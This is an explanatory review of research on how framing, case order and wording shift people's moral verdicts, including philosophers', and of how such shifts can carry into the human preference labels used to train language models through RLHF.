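# Framing, order and wording effects in moral judgment and in the preference labels used to train AI

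## What are framing, order and wording effects, and where do moral comparisons enter AI training?

Moral judgments depend partly on how a case is presented. In a standard example, a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and a person can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People agree with pulling the lever more often when the question describes the act as saving the five than when it describes it as killing the one, even though they know in both cases that five will live and one will die. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) reported this effect in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, adding that their effects were not always large and did not always appear. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses the example to ask whether people are justified in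 relying on such intuitions.

The instability matters for artificial intelligence because companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on human choices. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and developers use many such picks to adjust the model. Some of these picks are moral judgments. If a person would have picked the other answer under a different instruction, or with the two answers swapped on the screen, the pick partly reflects how the choice was presented, and that effect enters the training data. The harm depends on how large these shifts are and whether they vary from pick to pick or push many picks the same way.

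### Framing, wording, order and position

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a different description of the same facts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made framing effects famous in 1981 with a choice between two public health programmes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used variants of this choice in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, including one in which a nuclear meltdown threatens 600 lives. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other offers a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 under either programme. A second version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under the first programme and there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies under the second. People tend to take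 the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

"Wording effect" is the broader term for any change in judgment that comes from the choice of words in the case or the question. Framing by gains and losses is the best-studied kind. The definition excludes changes of wording that change the question itself. For example, a person can consistently call an act permissible and deny that anyone is obliged to do it, because these are answers to two different questions.

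An order effect occurs when the cases a person has already judged change their judgment of the next one. Researchers test for it by giving one group case A and then case B, and another group B and then A. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) distinguish this from a change in judgment caused by the order of facts within a single case, such as good consequences before bad ones. They study only order effects between cases, the kind a person also encounters when working through a long queue of comparisons.

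A position effect is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears on the page, such as on the left or listed first. An order effect depends on the sequence in which people see things, and one study can involve both. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), some 70,000 visitors to a website judged three trolley cases in random order, with the two possible decisions for each case shown as pictures side by side. A visitor would show an order effect if their first verdict influenced their second, and a position effect if they favoured the left-hand picture because it was on the left.

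Usage in the literature is looser than this. Demaree-Cotton, for example, counts the order of cases as a kind of framing. The terms are worth keeping apart because the remedies differ. A researcher can counterbalance a study by showing A before B to half the participants and B before A to the rest, or by putting each option on the left half the time, so that the effects can offset each other. Counterbalancing does not address the effect of an instruction's wording when every participant reads the same words.

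### The Switch and Footbridge cases

Two trolley cases recur throughout this research. The lever case, called Switch, derives from a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. Judith Jarvis Thomson added the second case, Footbridge, in 1976, and many experimenters call it Push. It has no side track, and the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. Both cases sacrifice one person to save five, but across the countries in the study by Awad and colleagues, an average of 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge.

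The cases differ in at least two ways that could matter morally. The death in Switch is a side effect of saving the five, whereas in Footbridge it is the means of saving them. The Doctrine of the Double Effect, an old ethical principle, holds that killing as a means is worse than killing as a foreseen side effect. Footbridge also requires physical force against the victim. To separate these differences, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave some participants a variant called Drop, in which the man's death is still the means of saving the five, but a lever opens a trapdoor under him, so nobody touches him.

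A person can therefore have good reasons for judging Switch and Footbridge differently, but it is much harder to justify judging Switch differently depending on whether Footbridge came first.

### How researchers measure a shift

In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions of a case and the researcher compares the groups. In a within-subjects design, the same people judge both versions. Comparing groups reveals only the net change. If ten people would switch from "wrong" to "right" and ten others from "right" to "wrong", the totals would stay the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects designs alone cannot give an accurate estimate of how much framing changes moral judgments. The quantity of interest is the flip rate, the share of judgments that would reverse if only order, wording or occasion changed.

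Psychologists often report the size of a difference between groups as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). In an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, fifty participants judged five trolley cases, each with three workers in danger. Half began with Switch and ended with Push, and the other half saw the reverse order. On a scale from 1 (the person should not act at all) to 6 (he absolutely should), Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. The difference is 1.40 points and the standard deviation is about 1.47, so d is roughly 0.95, a strong effect from a small sample. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on framing and found a d of 0.50, or 0.22 after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

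### How human choices train a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for a goal such as giving good advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, infers the reward from people's judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to work in 2011 that inferred a system's objective from comparisons between behaviours.

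Before RLHF, a language model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate sample answers written by people. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes preference training as an additional signal that shows which of several answers a person prefers. This training has three steps.

1. The model produces two answers to one prompt, and a person, the rater, picks one. The task is a pairwise comparison and the recorded outcome is a preference label. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) the label is simply 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses. A label of this form holds no trace of how close the choice was or what the rater had judged a minute earlier.
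2. Developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a second model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score any number of answers that no rater ever saw, so whatever it has absorbed from the labels reaches well beyond them.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same labels, a method called direct preference optimisation.

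The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Fitting estimates the scores from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting scores are about one point apart.

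Fitting scores this way assumes that each answer has a single score, the same for every rater on every occasion, and that departures from it are independent random errors. The formula has no term for the side of the screen an answer appears on, the wording of the instruction or the previous comparison, so any shift these cause is either treated as chance or absorbed into the scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the broader assumptions behind RLHF: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept this as a reasonable approximation where one answer is plainly better, but doubt it for value-laden comparisons, where raters may have no settled view to report and may form one while answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference.

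### Which labels are moral, and which still come from people

Many comparisons have little to do with morality, such as those between a correct sum and an incorrect one. Ghafouri and colleagues list harmfulness, political neutrality, appropriateness, emotional support and controversial advice among the value-laden judgments. Judging refusals also involves values. If one answer explains how to get into a locked phone and the other declines to help, the rater has to weigh the risk of helping a thief against the risk of turning away the owner. The label records only which answer the rater preferred.

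Some of this material now comes from AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers, often using a written set of principles. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone and often includes synthetic data generated from such documents, but that human feedback remains central. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on RLHF, and one major provider also uses Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback. It adds that companies disclose little about the process, so the exact share of human labels in any given system is largely guesswork.

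Replacing the human rater with a model does not by itself remove the problem. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* defines bias in AI labels as any difference between the AI's choice probabilities and those of humans. By that definition, an AI judge that copied every human wording effect exactly would count as unbiased.

### Random and systematic error

Whether many labels can make up for the faults of each one depends on whether their errors are random or systematic. JCGM (2012), the international committee that standardises measurement terms, defines random error as error that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, and systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably. Suppose a person who weighs exactly 70 kilos owns two bathroom scales. The first has a random error of typically one kilo, too high or too low, so the average of 100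 independent readings will typically be off by only about a tenth of a kilo. The second has a systematic error because it always reads two kilos high, and even the average of a million readings is 72.

Even for the first scale, averaging depends on independence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discussing his book *Noise* on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, stresses that combining judgments reduces scatter when people make them independently. Once people can see what others chose, early choices pull later ones toward them.

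The same human tendency can produce random error or systematic bias, depending on how the developer sets up the task. For example, raters may tend to prefer the answer on the left. If software assigns the sides at random, this habit makes the labels less informative but favours neither answer on average. If the newer model's answer is always on the left, the habit favours that model in every comparison. Similarly, shuffling the queue separately for each rater scatters the effects of order, while a fixed queue repeats them.

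Wording effects are hard to correct because a labelling project normally gives all its raters the same instructions. Any slant in those instructions affects every rater, so adding more raters doesn't remove it. A developer could measure the slant and correct for it, but only by having some raters work from a different wording. A dataset collected under a single set of instructions doesn't allow that comparison.

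## How far do order and wording shift ordinary people's moral verdicts?

In Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, participants chose between two health programmes for a disease that threatened 600 people. Of those who read that the programme with the certain outcome would save 200 people, 72% favoured it, compared with only 22% of those who read that 400 people would die under it.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, estimated the usual size of such effects from 109 articles with 49,564 participants. They included only studies that described the same options once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, with equal expected outcomes. In studies where different groups read the two descriptions, the average d was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). An effect of this size means that if one description splits a group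 evenly between two answers, about 70% of a group that reads the other description will give the answer it favours. By a standard conversion, the original result of 72% against 22% corresponds to a d of about 1.2, so the most famous demonstration is more than twice as strong as the average.

The size of the framing effect depended little on who took part or where. Students and other participants showed similar effects (0.52 and 0.46), and online and laboratory experiments gave nearly the same average. Scenarios with lives at stake averaged 0.51 and milder ones 0.43, a gap that could be chance, though only 25 results came from milder scenarios. The choice of problem mattered somewhat, since the unaltered disease problem averaged 0.55 and everything else 0.46. Individual results also vary much more than chance would produce. Judging by McDonald and colleagues' estimate of the spread, some set-ups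 should show almost no framing effect and others an effect twice the average.

Most of this evidence comes from the disease problem and close variants of it. Of some 240 separate results, 116 used the problem unchanged and another 91 altered only a feature such as the number of lives or the type of catastrophe. Participants are asked which programme they favour, not which is morally right. McDonald and colleagues count a decision on behalf of other people as a moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton left the problem out of her review because it calls for a choice, and she notes that questions about what to choose seem to produce larger effects than questions about moral beliefs. This objection is weaker for preference labels, because raters also pick an option without saying whether it is morally right.

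### Correcting for unpublished results

The average of 0.50 is probably too high because journals prefer positive results. Small studies give imprecise estimates, so if all of them were published, about as many would fall far below the true effect as far above it. McDonald and colleagues plotted each result against its precision and found almost no small studies with estimates on the low side. They also found that results clustered right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

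They used a procedure called trim-and-fill to estimate how the missing studies would have changed the average. It adds imaginary results to the empty side of the plot until the plot is symmetrical. It added 93, more than a quarter of the enlarged set, and the average fell to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28. An effect of that size would shift an even split to roughly 59 to 41.

The corrected figure depends on an assumption about why the plot is lopsided. If small studies found larger effects because they used stronger manipulations, for example, the procedure removes part of a real effect. McDonald and colleagues also suspect that the cluster at the significance threshold arose because some researchers, knowingly or not, adjusted their analyses until a result counted as significant. Adding mirror-image studies does not correct for that. They conclude that the effect is between a quarter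 and a half of a standard deviation. That range represents the evidence more fairly than either figure alone, and even its lower end is clearly above zero.

### What happens when the order changes

Research on order effects is smaller and more scattered. Most experiments pair a case that most people accept with one that most people reject.

Petrinovich and O'Neill gave participants three series of dilemmas, each in two opposite orders, and concluded that order had a major effect only in the series made up entirely of trolley cases. Wiegmann and colleagues later reanalyzed the ratings case by case. In one series, with 59 people, Switch came either before or after two medical dilemmas in which a healthy person must die to save five patients. Agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 on a scale from −5 to +5 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last, while ratings of the medical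 dilemmas hardly changed. In the all-trolley series, also with 59 people, order changed the ratings of Switch but not those of Footbridge. In a series of five more varied dilemmas, with 70 people, order changed the ratings of only one case. A search through old data will turn up some differences by chance, so the pattern in this reanalysis is only suggestive.

*An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem* (Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 2008) found the same pattern using only Switch and Footbridge. When Switch came first, 94% of participants found it acceptable to divert the trolley and 34% thought it obligatory. When Footbridge came first, those figures were 78% and 11%. Approval of pushing the man was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

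Wiegmann and colleagues designed their five-case experiment to make the order effect as large as possible, choosing the three cases between Switch and Push so that each differed only slightly from the one before. Judging Switch last rather than first lowered its average rating enough to reverse the majority verdict. Of the 25 people who judged it first, 17 agreed that the trolley should be diverted, compared with 8 of the 25 who judged it last. Because the groups were small, Demaree-Cotton advises giving more weight to larger studies.

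*Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) used a much larger sample of 740 people recruited online. Its trolley cases included Loop, in which the side track bends back towards the five and only the body of the man standing on it stops the trolley. On a nine-point scale where higher numbers mean less acceptable, the three trolley cases together averaged 3.73 when Switch came first and 4.90 when Footbridge did. With Footbridge first, the average for Switch rose by about one point, from 3.1 to 4.1, and Loop by nearly two, from about 3.0 to 4.8, while Footbridge rose by only 0.4, from 5.1 to 5.5.

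Order effects also occur outside trolley cases. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) told participants about Nick, who is selling a 1984 Mazda. He knows that a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000 miles, and his has done 40,000. When the buyer, Kathy, asks which year had the defect, he lies and says 1983. Participants rated the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Demaree-Cotton reports that 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger when the stranger came first, but only 66% did when the friend came first. In a related comparison, 80% judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission when the omission came first, and 50% did when the act came first.

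In these experiments, as in the trolley experiments, condemnation carries over to the next case more easily than approval does. People who judge the milder wrong first readily condemn the graver one more severely, but people who judge the graver wrong first are slower to treat the milder one more leniently.

Demaree-Cotton reviewed experiments on order and wording effects. In those that found a significant effect, the two groups differed by about 20 percentage points on average. This average excludes comparisons with no significant effect, so the typical shift across all cases must be smaller. A difference between groups also doesn't show how many individuals would change their own verdict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found shifts among philosophers too, so expertise doesn't obviously prevent them.

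### Why Switch moves and Footbridge hardly does

To see which order distorts the verdict, Wiegmann and colleagues asked 100 other students to judge one case each. Switch averaged 4.45 on their six-point scale and Push 1.95. The group that began with Switch stayed close to the isolated ratings throughout the sequence, while the group that began with Push rated every later case lower than people did in isolation. Individual disapproval also tended to persist more than approval. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 still disapproved when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved by the time they reached Push.

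A wish to look consistent does not fully explain these order effects. Lanteri and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Unger, who found that his students' answers depended on which versions they had already seen and attributed this to a wish to express consistent opinions. But that wish should also make someone who has approved of diverting the trolley more inclined to approve of pushing the man, and the experiments show little sign of this. The explanation needs an addition, for instance that people see a narrower range of reasonable answers to Footbridge, so a wish for consistency can have little effect on their answers there.

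Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. A person who rejects the push may therefore formulate a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also applies to Switch. Someone who starts by approving of Switch would form no such rule to apply to later cases. This explanation fits the direction of the effect, but their experiment recorded only ratings, so it could not show whether anyone was thinking of such a rule.

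Lanteri and colleagues favour an explanation based on emotion. They draw on brain-imaging work by Joshua Greene and others, in which dilemmas involving direct personal harm activated areas associated with emotion, while more distant harms activated areas associated with working memory. On this view, the emotional reaction to pushing a man is too strong for earlier cases to alter, and once aroused it influences the less emotional reasoning about Switch. The evidence is indirect, because their experiment compared answers and did not measure emotion.

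Some of the support for the emotional account came from response times. People took longer to approve of a personal killing, as if they first had to overcome a feeling. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, found this delay only when the text left out the consequences of doing nothing. When the text fully described the consequences of both options, people who chose to save the five answered faster than those who did not, even in the versions with a push. This weakens one argument for the emotional account but doesn't show what causes the order effect.

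Another explanation, proposed by Wiegmann and Waldmann and summarised by Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, is that an unambiguous case can shift judgments of an ambiguous one towards its own, but not the reverse. Footbridge is unambiguous because saving the five is impossible without killing the man, whereas in Switch the trolley might conceivably stop before it reaches the lone worker. Leloup and colleagues tested the idea on two questions instead of two dilemmas. They used everyday stories involving no deaths, such as one about a worker who loads a heavy box onto a shelf above a colleague, and asked both how wrong the act was and how much punishment it deserved. Punishment is the more ambiguous question because people weigh both intention and outcome, whereas wrongness depends mainly on intention. As the ambiguity account predicts,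 asking about wrongness first changed the answers about punishment, but asking about punishment first did not change the answers about wrongness.

### Order effects in legal cases

Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, applied the method to law in five studies with 1,023 participants. In one study, 199 people acted as judges and decided whether to grant a man's application to end his life in hospital so that his organs could save two other patients. He had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 61 of 98 people granted the application, but only 39 of 101 did when it followed the depression case, so the majority decision reversed. The average acceptability of the depression case was low in either position, at 33 out of 100 when first and 27 when second.

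The results so far match the trolley experiments, but those of the next study, with 210 participants, do not. It adapted a real English case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a crew member. In the "captain" version, the three men draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. In the "apprentice" version, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the youngest man in his sleep. Participants rated how reasonable it was for the survivors to plead that circumstances had forced them. The apprentice version's average rating was 51.5 out of 100 when it came first and 36.2 when it followed the captain version. Ratings of this harsher case moved away from those of the milder one, while ratings of the captain version changed only slightly.

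Troop and Lagnado replicated the result with 300 new participants. Seventy-two of the 102 who read only the apprentice version convicted, compared with 90 of the 98 who had judged the captain version first.

A wish for consistency cannot explain a verdict that becomes less like the one before it, and 88% of participants in the first lifeboat study preferred judging each case on its own merits to treating similar cases alike. The lifeboat result also limits Wiegmann and colleagues' rule that the verdict on a case shifts only after a case that people judge more harshly. The emotional account does not explain the result either, because the secret killing of a sleeping apprentice is surely the more disturbing of the two cases.

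Troop and Lagnado therefore considered salience, meaning that one case draws attention to a fact that matters in the next. After reading about the lottery, people may realise that the captain and mate had a fairer way to choose. To test this, they gave a third group the apprentice version with short closing speeches, in which the prosecutor pointed out that the men could have drawn lots. In this group 75 of 100 people convicted, which is not reliably different from the 72 of 102 who convicted without the hint. Troop and Lagnado leave open the possibility that a brief, neutral remark has less effect than deciding a whole case oneself. So far, none of the explanations accounts for all the results, and more than one mechanism may be involved. It is also hard to predict which of two new cases will be judged differently when their order changes, and in which direction the verdicts will shift,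 so order effects are difficult to correct for afterwards.

### What the choice of words changes

Petrinovich and O'Neill gave half their participants a set of dilemmas in the "kill" wording and the other half the same set in the "save" wording, and the wording had a strong effect on answers to the trolley problem. Changing who acts has effects about as large as the order effects, but it is less clear what they mean. Demaree-Cotton lists an experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz in which 65% found it permissible to divert the trolley when the text put "you" at the lever, and 90% when it put "John" there. In another, by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, a man can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among participants without philosophical training, 19% thought they themselves would have an obligation to shoot, while 53% thought "Jim" would. Demaree-Cotton doubts that wording alone explains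 these differences. Readers know their own motives and abilities, and can guess how they would live with the act afterwards, but they know none of this about John or Jim. If these things affect what a person ought to do, the two versions describe different situations.

The word used to ask for a judgment seems to matter much less. O'Hara and colleagues assigned each of their 740 participants one of four adjectives, "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and put "morally" before it for half of them. Everyone rated fifteen stories about matters such as lying, incest and negligent driving. On the nine-point scale, average disapproval was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The widest gap is about a third of a point, while the order of the trolley cases in the same experiment shifted ratings by more than a point. Adding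 "morally" lowered disapproval by a fifth of a point.

These small differences appeared only for certain topics. The adjective changed ratings of victimless offences and of disgusting ways of eating, and "morally" had a clear effect only on the eating cases. O'Hara and colleagues found no wording effects for deceit, for cases where luck decides whether a careless driver kills someone, or for a comparison of harmful with merely offensive conduct. Where wording did matter, it changed the strength of the verdict but did not turn average disapproval into approval. In the trolley cases, when Switch came first, participants who rated how "blameworthy" each act was gave all three cases similar ratings, so the usual difference between Switch and Footbridge disappeared for that word.

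The experiment had enough participants to detect small effects, so its null results are informative. Still, O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that having each person judge such varied situations may have pushed the results towards no difference. They also mention survey research in which people are reluctant to "forbid" something but quite willing to "not allow" it, though the two are equivalent. Swapping a word for a near-synonym can therefore change the answers to some questions but not others.

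Much larger shifts appear when researchers rewrite the whole question. Kusev and colleagues gave each of 299 people one trolley dilemma. The ordinary version explained what would happen if the person acted and asked whether acting was appropriate. The fuller version also said that doing nothing would save the one and kill the five, and it asked people to choose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. The share who chose to save the five rose from 27% with the ordinary version to 83% with the fuller one. When saving the five required pushing someone, the share rose from 10% (8 of 83 people) to 77% (53 of 69).

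Kusev and colleagues conclude that the ordinary text omits half the relevant information and that people reason better once they have it. Their experiment does not establish this, because it changed the description and the question together. The new question also describes leaving the trolley alone as "sacrificing" five people, which someone who distinguishes killing from letting die would dispute. The result does show that the same people could look either strongly opposed to or strongly in favour of sacrificing one to save five, depending on how a researcher presents the options.

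### Which verdicts hold steady

Verdicts shift less when the case is clear. Leloup and colleagues found order effects mostly in the hardest judgments, where intention and outcome conflicted. In one of their experiments, 37 people assigned 0 to 6 punishment tokens in each of 64 everyday stories. Revealing an intention to harm at the end of the story instead of before the outcome raised the average punishment from 3.74 to 3.86, a difference of little practical importance.

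Agreement among raters is a poor guide to whether their verdicts would hold if the order changed. In Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, opinion on Footbridge was almost evenly divided but barely moved, while the far more popular verdict on Switch dropped by 16 points. People who are evenly split may still be sure of their answers, and a large majority may have only a mild preference. The verdict on a single act can also be firm when comparisons between acts are not. Few people would call Nick's lie acceptable in either order, but whether they thought it was worse to tell it to a friend depended noticeably on which version they read first.

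Demaree-Cotton points to research outside moral psychology in which framing effects shrank or vanished when people had firm attitudes, as many do on abortion, or when the matter concerned them personally. She infers that ordinary moral convictions may be more stable than verdicts on trolley problems, since experimenters choose dilemmas for their difficulty. She says this still needs testing. The legal cases are a reason for caution. A decision about a patient's wish to die is closer to real life than a runaway trolley, and many people have views on it, but the majority still changed sides.

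Finally, order seems to affect judgments of a case less when the case differs from those before it. Petrinovich and O'Neill found their main order effect in the series that contained only trolley problems. In earlier work, presenting Switch straight after Footbridge only reduced approval of Switch, but the majority verdict reversed in the experiment where participants reached Switch through a series of close variants. Wiegmann and colleagues think that small steps make it hard to see any one case as fundamentally different from the last. However, they did not vary similarity within a single experiment, so the comparison is between studies with different participants and questions.

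## Are professional philosophers steadier?

Philosophers often use judgments about imagined cases as evidence. For example, most people think a doctor must not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, and philosophers count this judgment against theories that require us always to save the most lives. Such judgments are poor evidence if they change with the order of the cases. However, most of the people in these experiments had no training in ethics. In what is called the expertise defence, several philosophers argue that trained philosophers' judgments should resist irrelevant influences, so findings about lay people do not carry over to them, just as lay people's mistaken hunches about motion are no reason to doubt physics.

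Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that this defence depends on two factual claims: philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and irrelevant factors influence philosophers' intuitions less. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two kinds of expertise that could support the defence. One is mastery, as in chess, where an average club player beats an international master in fewer than one game in a hundred. The other is immunity, which requires only that experts are less easily distracted than lay people, even if their verdicts are otherwise much the same. Immunity is easier to test, because a researcher can measure whether a verdict changes without knowing which verdict is correct.

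### The first test

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people who had no graduate degree. It used three types of cases. The first contrasted harm as a means with harm as a side effect, as in Push and Switch. The second concerned moral luck, as when one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. The third contrasted acts with omissions, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest versus failing to offer him one.

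Order effects were about the same size in all three groups. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that 54% of philosophers gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. As with lay people, judging Push first made philosophers harsher on Switch. Schwitzgebel (2015) acknowledges that, even with a net shift of 19 percentage points, most philosophers might give the same answer in either order.

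The order of the cases also seemed to affect which general principles philosophers accepted. At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. People who rate Push as worse than Switch can cite the doctrine as a reason, and those who rate the two the same have a motive to reject it.

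Among philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap was wider when the order of the moral luck cases influenced answers in the same direction. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 70% then endorsed the doctrine in one arrangement and 28% in the other. Among ethics specialists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%. All of them had read the same cases by then. Schwitzgebel thinks that order influenced how many philosophers judged the cases, and that they then chose a principle to fit those judgments. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not shift in this way, perhaps because fewer of them saw how it applied to the cases.

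### A larger test, with time to reflect

In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist order and framing effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. They then judged two problems of the kind Tversky and Kahneman devised, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths.

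Participants rated the trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across both groups, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, crossing the midpoint from good to bad. Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as those of other academics, and the samples were large enough to detect all but a small difference between the groups in these ratings.

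The wording of the disaster problems had an even larger effect. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when told how many people would die, and 32% when told how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap of 47 points nearly matches the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment. Participants then saw a second problem with the opposite wording, and their choices on it shifted partway towards those people made under the first wording.

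Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine different versions and descriptions of the case, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions had some effect, since the median time on the first trolley case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds, and the share who rated the two trolley cases the same fell from 54% to 39%. But order and framing shifted this group's answers as much as the other participants' answers. This is good evidence that a short pause is not a remedy, but weaker evidence about the months of argument that may go into a philosophical paper.

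Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the study, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these subgroups showed smaller effects, which suggests that asking people whether their views are stable is a poor way to find those with stable views. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, while among the remaining philosophers it rose only from 42% to 52%. That comparison includes just 99 specialists and is one of many that Schwitzgebel and Cushman made, so it does not show that specialists are less steady.

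The effect on principles did not replicate. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a difference well within chance. Unlike the earlier questionnaire, the 2015 one left out the moral luck cases and put the disaster problems between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few to show whether the earlier 16-point shift was real. One result hinted that cases can influence principles. Philosophers who had read Drop were more likely than those who had read Push to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them less personally, by 32% to 22%. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

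### Would a real expert give a new answer each time?

The philosopher Regina Rini found the 2012 result puzzling. If someone asked Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for decades, whether we may save a drowning child in front of us but give nothing to the distant poor, he would remember his usual answer rather than work out a new one. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should likewise recall their old verdicts, whatever the order of the questions. Rini suspects that the philosophers whose answers changed with the order had never settled on a verdict. That would do little harm to philosophy, provided they do not base arguments on these intuitions.

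The 2015 questions about familiarity and stability were partly a response to this objection. Rini replied that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable, so their answers may not identify those whose opinions are stable. She would rather test philosophers who use a particular intuition in their own work and believe it is reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman agree that the effects may disappear at some level of expertise, and would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson to change her mind about Footbridge because of the order of the questions. But Schwitzgebel adds that the success of a philosophical argument depends on its readers, most of whom have never published on the trolley problem. A company that hires philosophers as raters will mostly get people like these readers.

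Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected instead that the first case may teach people something relevant to the second. Whether such a shift is a mistake is a separate question, but Schwitzgebel doubts that specialists learn much about such familiar cases in a few minutes. He concedes more to the complaint that the setting is artificial, since philosophers seldom judge one bare case after another with no argument in between. This is a reason for caution in applying the results to philosophy, but less of a reason in applying them to preference labels, because a rater's queue is more like the questionnaire than like a seminar.

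### Other influences on philosophers' verdicts

Tobia and colleagues tested whether moral judgments change when the person acting in a story is "you" rather than a named person. They gave 62 philosophers the case in which a visitor can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the visitor was "you", 36% said there was an obligation to shoot, compared with 9% when he was "Jim". In a second experiment, with 49 philosophers, 89% thought it permissible for "you" to divert the trolley, compared with 64% for "John". Students had shown the opposite pattern in both cases. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are still biased.

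Later evidence casts doubt on this result. Schwitzgebel (2012) describes an unpublished pilot study with a similar hostage case and about 200 philosophers for each wording. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 3.9 for "you" and 4.2 for "Nancy", a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because in the pilot Nancy would die too if she refused, and participants gave ratings instead of answering yes or no. But a larger experiment by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann also found no reliable effect in either philosophers or lay people.

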